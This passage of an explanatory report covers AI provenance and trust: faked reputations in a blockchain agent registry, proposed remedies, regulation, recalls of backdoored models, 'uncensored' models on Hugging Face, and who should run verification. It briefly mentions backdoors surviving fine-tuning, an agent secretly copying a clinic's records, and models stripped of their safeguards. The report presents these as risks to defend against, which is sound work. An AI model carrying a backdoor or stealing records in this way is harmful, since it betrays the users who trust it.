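| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
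| Rated agents with no feedback once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations did little more than reserve an ID number for an agent. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file but declared no service. More than 49,000 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, used the same description of a trading agent. The 3% to 15% may still overstate the share of working agents, because it includes any agent that declared a service, whether or not the service worked.

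The registry had still grown quickly. By October 2026, blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

### Why one rating was enough

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and its contract (the program that runs the registry) accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

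Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that attack but not a slower one. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect scores it needs to reach 90 is:

*n* × (90 − *m*) / (100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with 100 ratings and an average of 80 needs 100 more ratings, which would cost about 27 cents on Base. Most agents have far fewer ratings, so the median agent needs one more.

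Some reviewers recorded an agent's income in dollars instead of a score out of 100, and ratings labelled "review" mixed a five-point scale with a hundred-point one. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning, even when every reviewer is honest.

The registry blocks ratings from the account that owns an agent, but the owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. Reviewers can also rate an agent without having used it. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents usually accept.

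### How the researchers inferred coordination

A blockchain account needs coins to pay transaction fees, so someone usually has to send it some before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on back to the start. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same account. If one account had funded reviewers on two blockchains, they flagged those reviewers too.

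Shared funding is a reason to suspect that one person controls the accounts, but it doesn't prove it. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could share a funder, and a careful cheat could avoid the test by funding each account from a different source. The true share of coordinated reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged percentages.

The reviewers' behaviour makes the innocent explanation unlikely for some of the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of the chain's ratings. On Base, an operator had used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score. Only one of them made any further transactions. The main flagging method excluded accounts funded through contracts, so it probably missed some campaigns like this.

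The fake ratings didn't always raise scores. On Ethereum, the campaigns favoured agents that looked usable. Among agents with a valid file, a declared service and some unflagged feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points. On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost everything, including 98.5% of the rated agents with no file. That looks more like automatic bulk rating than an effort to promote particular agents.

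The study did not test whether the ratings caused anyone to lose money. Little money was at stake yet, because agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of 70 cents. That is still 259 times the median cost of pushing a score past 90.

Even honest scores might not have carried over from one blockchain to another. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two blockchains were almost unrelated.

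### What the designers intended

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that fake accounts can inflate ratings, and describes the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. The design leaves other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust and to calculate scores from those reviewers' ratings alone, rather than averaging all ratings. The deployed summary function requires the user to supply a list of reviewers.

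This is a fair defence of the design, since a public record can be useful without being a finished score. But Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for judging reviewers did not yet exist. The Helixa project calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but these help only the people who use Helixa. If the flags are right, a better formula also wouldn't help with 87% of the rated agents on Base, because they have no genuine feedback to calculate a score from.

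Selecting reviewers also reduces their privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that reviewers must be identifiable for the selection to work, and that anyone can list all the feedback a particular client has given an agent. A company might not want competitors to see which agents it hires and how often.

The 2025 draft required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, but this safeguard was removed before the launch. It would have prevented strangers from damaging a competitor's score, or from rating thousands of agents whose owners had never heard of them. It wouldn't have stopped owners from authorising their own fake accounts, though, and it might have let them refuse unhappy customers.

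### Proof of payment, checks and deposits

Xiong and colleagues recommend some simple repairs: a fixed scale for each kind of rating, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a median instead of an average. An attacker needs about half of the ratings to control a median. This is a strong defence for an agent with 1,552 ratings, but a weak one for the average rated agent, which had two to seven, depending on the blockchain.

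A more ambitious fix would be for the registry to accept feedback only from paying customers. Reviewers can already attach proof of payment, but nobody verifies it. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The registry would need to confirm that each reviewer had paid the agent before rating it.

A verified payment can still be fake. An owner with two accounts can pay $10 from one to the other and lose only the fees, much as Amazon sellers refund their paid reviewers. If a marketplace holds each payment until the job is finished and keeps 5%, a fake review backed by that $10 payment costs at least 50 cents, or about 185 times the median cost on Base. That makes posting fake ratings in bulk much more expensive, but it may not deter someone who hopes to steal $500.

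Independent validation would replace customers' opinions with a check of the work. The standard allows a validator to repeat the job, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on an attestation from protected hardware. None of these methods was available on the three main networks during the study, because nobody had yet deployed the validation registry there. Cryptographic proofs are also slow for large models, and researchers have forged hardware attestations. A dishonest operator could also set up its own validators, so users would have to choose whose checks to accept.

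Deposits give an agent something to lose. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer described a system called AgentChain, which works like this:

1. The customer pays into a shared account, and the agent that takes the job adds a deposit.
2. The agent submits its result, and anyone can challenge it within a set time.
3. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations first differ, until only one step remains. For a calculation with four billion steps, this takes 11 rounds.
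4. The contract carries out that step itself. The loser forfeits the deposit, and the winner receives it.

This suits calculations that always give the same result. A person or an agreed panel would still have to judge whether a translation was good, or whether an agent had secretly copied the clinic's letters. The deposit also has to exceed what the agent could gain by cheating.

### Limiting what a customer can lose

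AgentValve assumes that some fake agents will look trustworthy, and limits how much honest customers can pay them. It builds on the idea of measuring trust as flow through a network. Each link between two agents has a capacity in money, and a customer can pay an agent only if the links connecting them have enough spare capacity.

Suppose a cheat has persuaded honest agents to open two $10 links to its accounts. The cheat can create 10,000 more accounts and link them to each other for millions of dollars, but every payment from an honest customer still has to cross one of the two original links, so honest customers can have at most $20 at risk.

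A payment reserves capacity along its route until the customer gives feedback. After a $15 payment, only $5 of capacity is left for other payments to the cheat. If the customer is satisfied or neutral, the $15 of capacity becomes available again. If the customer is dissatisfied, that capacity is permanently removed, so the cheat can't use it again, but the customer doesn't get the money back.

Cheats might also pose as customers and leave bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. To do this, they first have to pay honest agents, and the limit on route length caps the damage. If a route can have at most four links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents.

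Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake accounts and simulated payments. Losses stayed within the limit, as expected from the mathematics. As with EigenTrust, the guarantee depends on somebody choosing honest starting members. It also covers only payments, so it doesn't limit the harm from an agent that steals patients' records, which could do far more than $20 of damage.

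The fees may be a problem too. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is small for a $50 job. But many agents charge for each request, and a customer wouldn't pay four cents to approve a one-cent payment. A related Ethereum proposal would record levels of trust between agents instead of reserving money. It would record chains of endorsements, and any agent could refuse to rely on another regardless of who else had endorsed it.

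### When a good name is for sale

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. The buyer gets the agent's number and record, and can change the file that describes the agent. So a buyer could put a different model, instructions and service behind a name with years of good ratings. One participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that an agent might not behave the same way after a sale.

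Large transfers of identities have already taken place, but they aren't evidence that reputations are being traded. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as a platform registering agents for its users.

Companies have long sold their names along with their businesses. In a 1999 paper, the economist Steven Tadelis showed that when customers can't see a change of owner, people will buy good names, and some of the buyers will be worse than the sellers. A good business has a reason to buy a good name because it can maintain it, but so does a bad one, because it would struggle to earn a good name itself.

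Tadelis's 2002 paper found that letting owners sell their names can keep them honest. Sellers who are about to leave a market normally have little reason to stay honest, as eBay's departing sellers showed, but those who can sell their name have a reason to protect it until they leave. Suppose an agent's owner plans to retire and could make $50 by cheating a final customer. If the name would sell for $200 intact and nothing after a bad review, the owner makes more money by staying honest. Tadelis also found that making these sales visible to customers can leave people worse off overall, because owners have less reason to look after a name that loses its value when sold.

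That result applies to businesses whose buyers want to go on trading. It is less reassuring when someone can buy a name for $200 and use it to steal $500 in an afternoon. For agents that handle money or private records, customers should be able to see that an identity has been sold, and ratings from before the sale should count for less. The blockchain already records every transfer of the token, but it doesn't show a sale in which the owner hands over the key to the account or sells the company that holds the account.

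## What do governments require, and who should run the infrastructure?

By December 2026 the EU, the United States and China all had rules or guidance on documenting AI models, but none of their main laws required published models to carry a signature that users could check. The strictest duties fall on companies that develop large models. A volunteer who compresses such a model and gives it away, as the clinic's volunteer did, usually has no duties.

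### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Since August 2025 the provider of a new model has had to do four things:

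- keep technical documentation about the model's design, training and testing, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The documentation has to cover the provenance of the training data, but a written description is enough. The Commission's voluntary code of practice comes closer to asking for evidence. Its documentation form has a field for proof of the model's authenticity "where available", such as a hash, and another for any earlier model that the provider modified.

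Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence is free and the provider publishes the weights and basic information about the model. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to use more than 3.3 trillion to reach the threshold. A typical fine-tuner might use 100 million, about 33,000 times too few. Compressing a model involves no training, and removing its safeguards takes very little. The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves out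 most of the people who could quietly make a model harmful.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

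### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a machine-readable list of their software's components, covering at least those that the product uses directly. They will also have to check third-party components, protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and distribute updates securely. Manufacturers usually protect updates by signing them, although the Act doesn't mention signatures.

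The Act clearly covers a model that a company sells as part of a product. If the clinic bought a letter-summarising program, the program's manufacturer would be responsible for the model inside it. It is less clear whether a file of weights on its own counts as software, because the Act defines software as computer code. The Act doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, and hosting files on an open repository doesn't by itself make a hub a supplier.

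Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, as "stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in the software they help develop, but regulators can't fine them. A foundation that maintains a machine-learning library could be a steward, but the volunteer could not, because only organisations can take this role.

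### The United States, the G7 and China

US guidance is more specific than EU law about signatures, but it is optional. In 2024 the standards agency NIST recommended that developers provide hashes or signatures for models and track the provenance of a model's components and derivatives. Federal purchasing rules rely on documents instead. Since early 2026, agencies buying language models have had to ask for information such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a general requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure development, but agencies can still demand attestations or component lists.

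The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

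An auditor could usefully check that the weights a company releases are the ones it tested, and the January standards could require this. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves", and the companies will choose their own auditors. As with trust seals, an audit is informative only if a bad company would fail it. Outsiders would also need to see the results, and the government's record on openness is mixed. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained on 9 September that the government had not published its separate framework for reviewing the most advanced models.

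The G7 countries have concentrated on bills of materials. Their cybersecurity agencies set out a shared vision in June 2025 and published minimum elements for AI systems on 12 May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the guidance groups the elements into seven clusters. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary but could help companies that follow it meet some duties under the AI Act.

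The AI list adds to the ordinary software list (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated the ordinary list in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It applies to all software, including AI and open-source software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. CISA's 2025 draft had proposed a hash for every component, so that users could match an entry to a file on disk.

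In China, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. Services built on a model that another company has already filed can go through a simpler local registration, and they must display the model's name and filing number. This tells users which model the company says it uses, but gives them no way to verify it. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, which identify the origin of the content but not of the model.

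| Rules | Binding? | What they ask for | Signature on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Documentation and a summary of training content | Not required |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, with most duties from December 2027 | Flaw reports, component lists and secure updates | Not required by name |
| NIST's 2024 guidance | No | Secure development practices | Recommended, or a hash |
| White House accord | No | Safety teams, audits and board oversight | Standards due in January |
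| G7 minimum elements | No | A bill of materials for AI | No binding requirement |
| China's filing rules | Yes | A security assessment and a filing number | Not required |

### Recalling a dangerous model

The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but nobody can delete an open model from every computer that holds a copy. In practice, a recall would mean removing the model from hubs, warning its users and getting their software to block it, and provenance would help with each step.

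Exact copies of a model are easy to find because they share a hash. The copy of timdedid's malicious model in Ollama's library was found this way. Fine-tuned and compressed versions have different hashes, so the hub needs to know their lineage. Suppose a faulty model has 50 fine-tuned descendants, each with 10 compressed copies. If 15 of the fine-tuners didn't name the parent, a search of declared parents would miss those 15 models and their 150 copies, or 30% of the 550 files. The hub could look for the missing ones by comparing weights, but only among the models it hosts.

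A descendant doesn't necessarily inherit the fault. Further training may have weakened a backdoor, for example, so the hub should warn users of all 550 files but test them before deleting any permanently. If the danger is urgent, it could suspend the files before testing them.

The clinic could then search its bill of materials for the hashes in the recall notice. The notice would need a signature too, and the clinic would have to decide whose notices to accept. Otherwise, someone could easily shut down a competitor's model by forging a recall.

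### Liability and licences

When a model causes harm, provenance can help establish who made the faulty part. This matters more under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

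Suppose the clinic's program leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary and a patient is harmed. A company that sold the program can be liable for the defect even if the fault came from a free model it built in. The volunteer who compressed that model without commercial purpose would not be liable under the directive. The company would therefore want a record of exactly which file it used, and a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence.

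If the clinic downloaded the volunteer's model itself, the patient might have no manufacturer to claim compensation from, and would probably have to argue that the clinic was careless. A record of checks before installation would help the clinic's defence. But a signature can't show which of the original training, the compression and the clinic's instructions contributed to the error. Somebody would have to test each version to find out.

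Licences raise a simpler question, because a model's owner mainly has to show that another model derives from it. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model built from it to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name, which is a basic form of provenance enforced by contract. A signed lineage record could include the parent's licence automatically, so honest publishers would be less likely to drop its terms by mistake. The owner would still need a lineage test and a court to enforce the licence against dishonest publishers.

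### Models with their safeguards removed

In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags such as "uncensored". These models are a hard test for provenance, although they made up only about 0.2% of the hub's models.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that the publisher had this purpose, since some users want a model that answers everything. The hub's decisions have been hard to predict. In early October it took down a model explicitly advertised for cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions, and it did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker.

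These 6,500 models were easy to find because their publishers labelled them. The count is therefore a minimum, and a rule that banned every model with such a tag would mostly lead publishers to leave the tag off. The hub would then have to run its own tests. It could compare a new upload's weights with those of well-known models and, if it found a match, check whether the upload still refused the harmful requests that its parent refuses. It should compare the upload with the right parent, because a raw model that has never had safety training doesn't refuse much either.

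Signatures help little here because they protect users from being deceived about a model, and someone who downloads an uncensored model usually knows what it is. The publisher and the user both want the exchange, and any harm falls on somebody else. A hostile publisher won't sign under a real name, and a user who wants the model won't insist on a real name. A hub could refuse all unsigned models, but that would also exclude many harmless ones, and the publisher could sign with a new account or move the files elsewhere.

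Removing the models from the largest hub would still make them harder to find. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering models without safeguards to everyone. A takedown therefore helps most against people with little skill, and does little against a capable group, which needs only the original weights.

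### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that makes these decisions, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulators' approval.

The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and let it harm rivals, according to Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department declined to comment, and the report relied on two unnamed people.

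According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's securities filing promises that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone, that people can keep sharing the models they choose, and that it will support other companies' chips. The promise that nobody will need Nvidia's computers to use Hugging Face comes only from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. DW reported that Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue also said it would remain an independently neutral platform within Nvidia.

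An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argued that Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep those promises, because developers could leave a hub that favoured its chips. But the four promises cover access and hardware, not how the hub will rank models, which publishers it will verify or how quickly it will act on complaints.

Those choices matter because Nvidia is also a publisher. Huang describes it as the largest contributor to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, and it already signs the models in its own catalogue. If the hub began to rank signed models higher, users would benefit, but so would Nvidia, because many of its competitors don't have a signing system ready. An outsider could not easily tell whether the company had made the change for safety or for profit.

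According to an analyst in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia could also see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did. Nvidia's chip rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were among Hugging Face's earlier investors. They will be paid for their shares, but their customers' downloads would then pass through Nvidia's servers.

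None of this shows that Nvidia would misuse the hub, and its money could pay for better scanning and automatic signing. But users would have no independent way to check whether it did. A public promise about rankings and verification would be more useful if an outside auditor could inspect how the hub applied the rules to Nvidia's own models.

### Hub, foundation, public body or competing verifiers?

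Running the infrastructure involves several jobs that different organisations could do, including storing files, checking publishers' identities, maintaining the transparency log and issuing recalls.

| Operator | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Sees every upload and can make checks automatic | Judges its competitors and may be judging itself |
| Non-profit foundation | Has no models of its own to promote | Depends on donors, who may be large developers |
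| Public body | Can demand records and order recalls | Political pressure, and powers that stop at the border |
| Competing verifiers | Users can drop a bad one | Publishers may choose the most lenient |

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority for websites run by a non-profit group, is an encouraging example of the second option. It became the largest in the world by issuing certificates automatically. Its sponsors include technology companies, but its checks are simple, because an applicant just has to prove control of a web address. Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes much more judgement, which gives donors more opportunity to apply pressure.

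Public funding isn't necessarily more reliable. The CVE programme, which gives known software flaws standard numbers, depends on a US government contract. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. A single country's agency might also struggle to win trust abroad. Chinese and American developers would each have reason to worry about an agency in the other country that could recall their models.

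Competing verifiers avoid dependence on one organisation, but accuracy depends on how users combine their decisions. Suppose three verifiers work independently, and each approves 2% of bad publishers and rejects 5% of good ones.

| The user accepts a publisher approved by | Bad publishers accepted | Good publishers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| At least two | 0.12% | 0.7% |
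| All three | 0.0008% | 14.3% |

Web browsers traditionally used the first rule, which is why one compromised certificate authority, DigiNotar, could endanger people who had never heard of it. Requiring two approvals is much safer and adds little burden for honest publishers. But the verifiers' mistakes would probably overlap, especially if they all used the same malware scanner, so the benefit would be smaller than in the table.

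Running the log is the easiest job to move out of the hub, because it needs little judgement and witnesses from several countries could check the log. A foundation could run it, and the log would constrain Nvidia as much as any other owner of the hub. Scanning and takedowns are better left to the hub, which has the files and can act within minutes, provided publishers can appeal to someone else. Only a public authority should be able to make a recall legally binding.

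### Anonymous publishers and traceable ones

All of these operators would have to decide whether publishers can remain anonymous. The case for traceable identity is strongest after something goes wrong. A victim needs someone to sue, whoever issues a recall needs someone to contact, and a banned publisher shouldn't be able to return under a new account. On ClawHub, 13 accounts published 575 malicious skills, and a reliable identity check might have made those accounts much harder to replace.

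The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders to collect the traders' names, addresses and identity documents, although small marketplaces are exempt. A large marketplace selling agents to consumers could fall under this rule, but a hub where people share models for free normally would not.

Anonymity has legitimate uses too. A researcher may want to release a model that embarrasses an employer or a government, and a student may not want a permanent public link to an early mistake. The people behind HonestAGI never gave their names when they accused Huawei of copying, but outsiders could compare the two models' weights without knowing who they were. Identity checks can also be expensive or impossible for people without the right papers, while a large company can easily afford them.

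South Korea's experience suggests that compulsory identification can achieve less than intended. From 2007 the government required large websites to verify the identity of commenters. Abusive comments fell only slightly, and in 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one of the country's largest internet companies. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the following year. The case shows that a database of verified identities can become a target, but it doesn't show that checks on publishers would fail, because comments are much less dangerous than malware.

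A hub could let anyone publish under a lasting pseudonym tied to a signing key, and require a confidential identity check only before a model reached the trending list or an agent installed a component automatically. The clinic's volunteer could then go on sharing compressed models with people who sought them out, without proving their identity. An attacker could also publish without the check, but would reach fewer strangers.

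An intermediary other than the hub should do the identity check and hold the names, as Chan and colleagues suggested for agents. That would keep the names from Nvidia, if it completes the purchase, and from anyone who broke into the hub. The intermediary would still need to resist attackers and improper government demands, and publishers in some countries would have good reason to doubt that it could.
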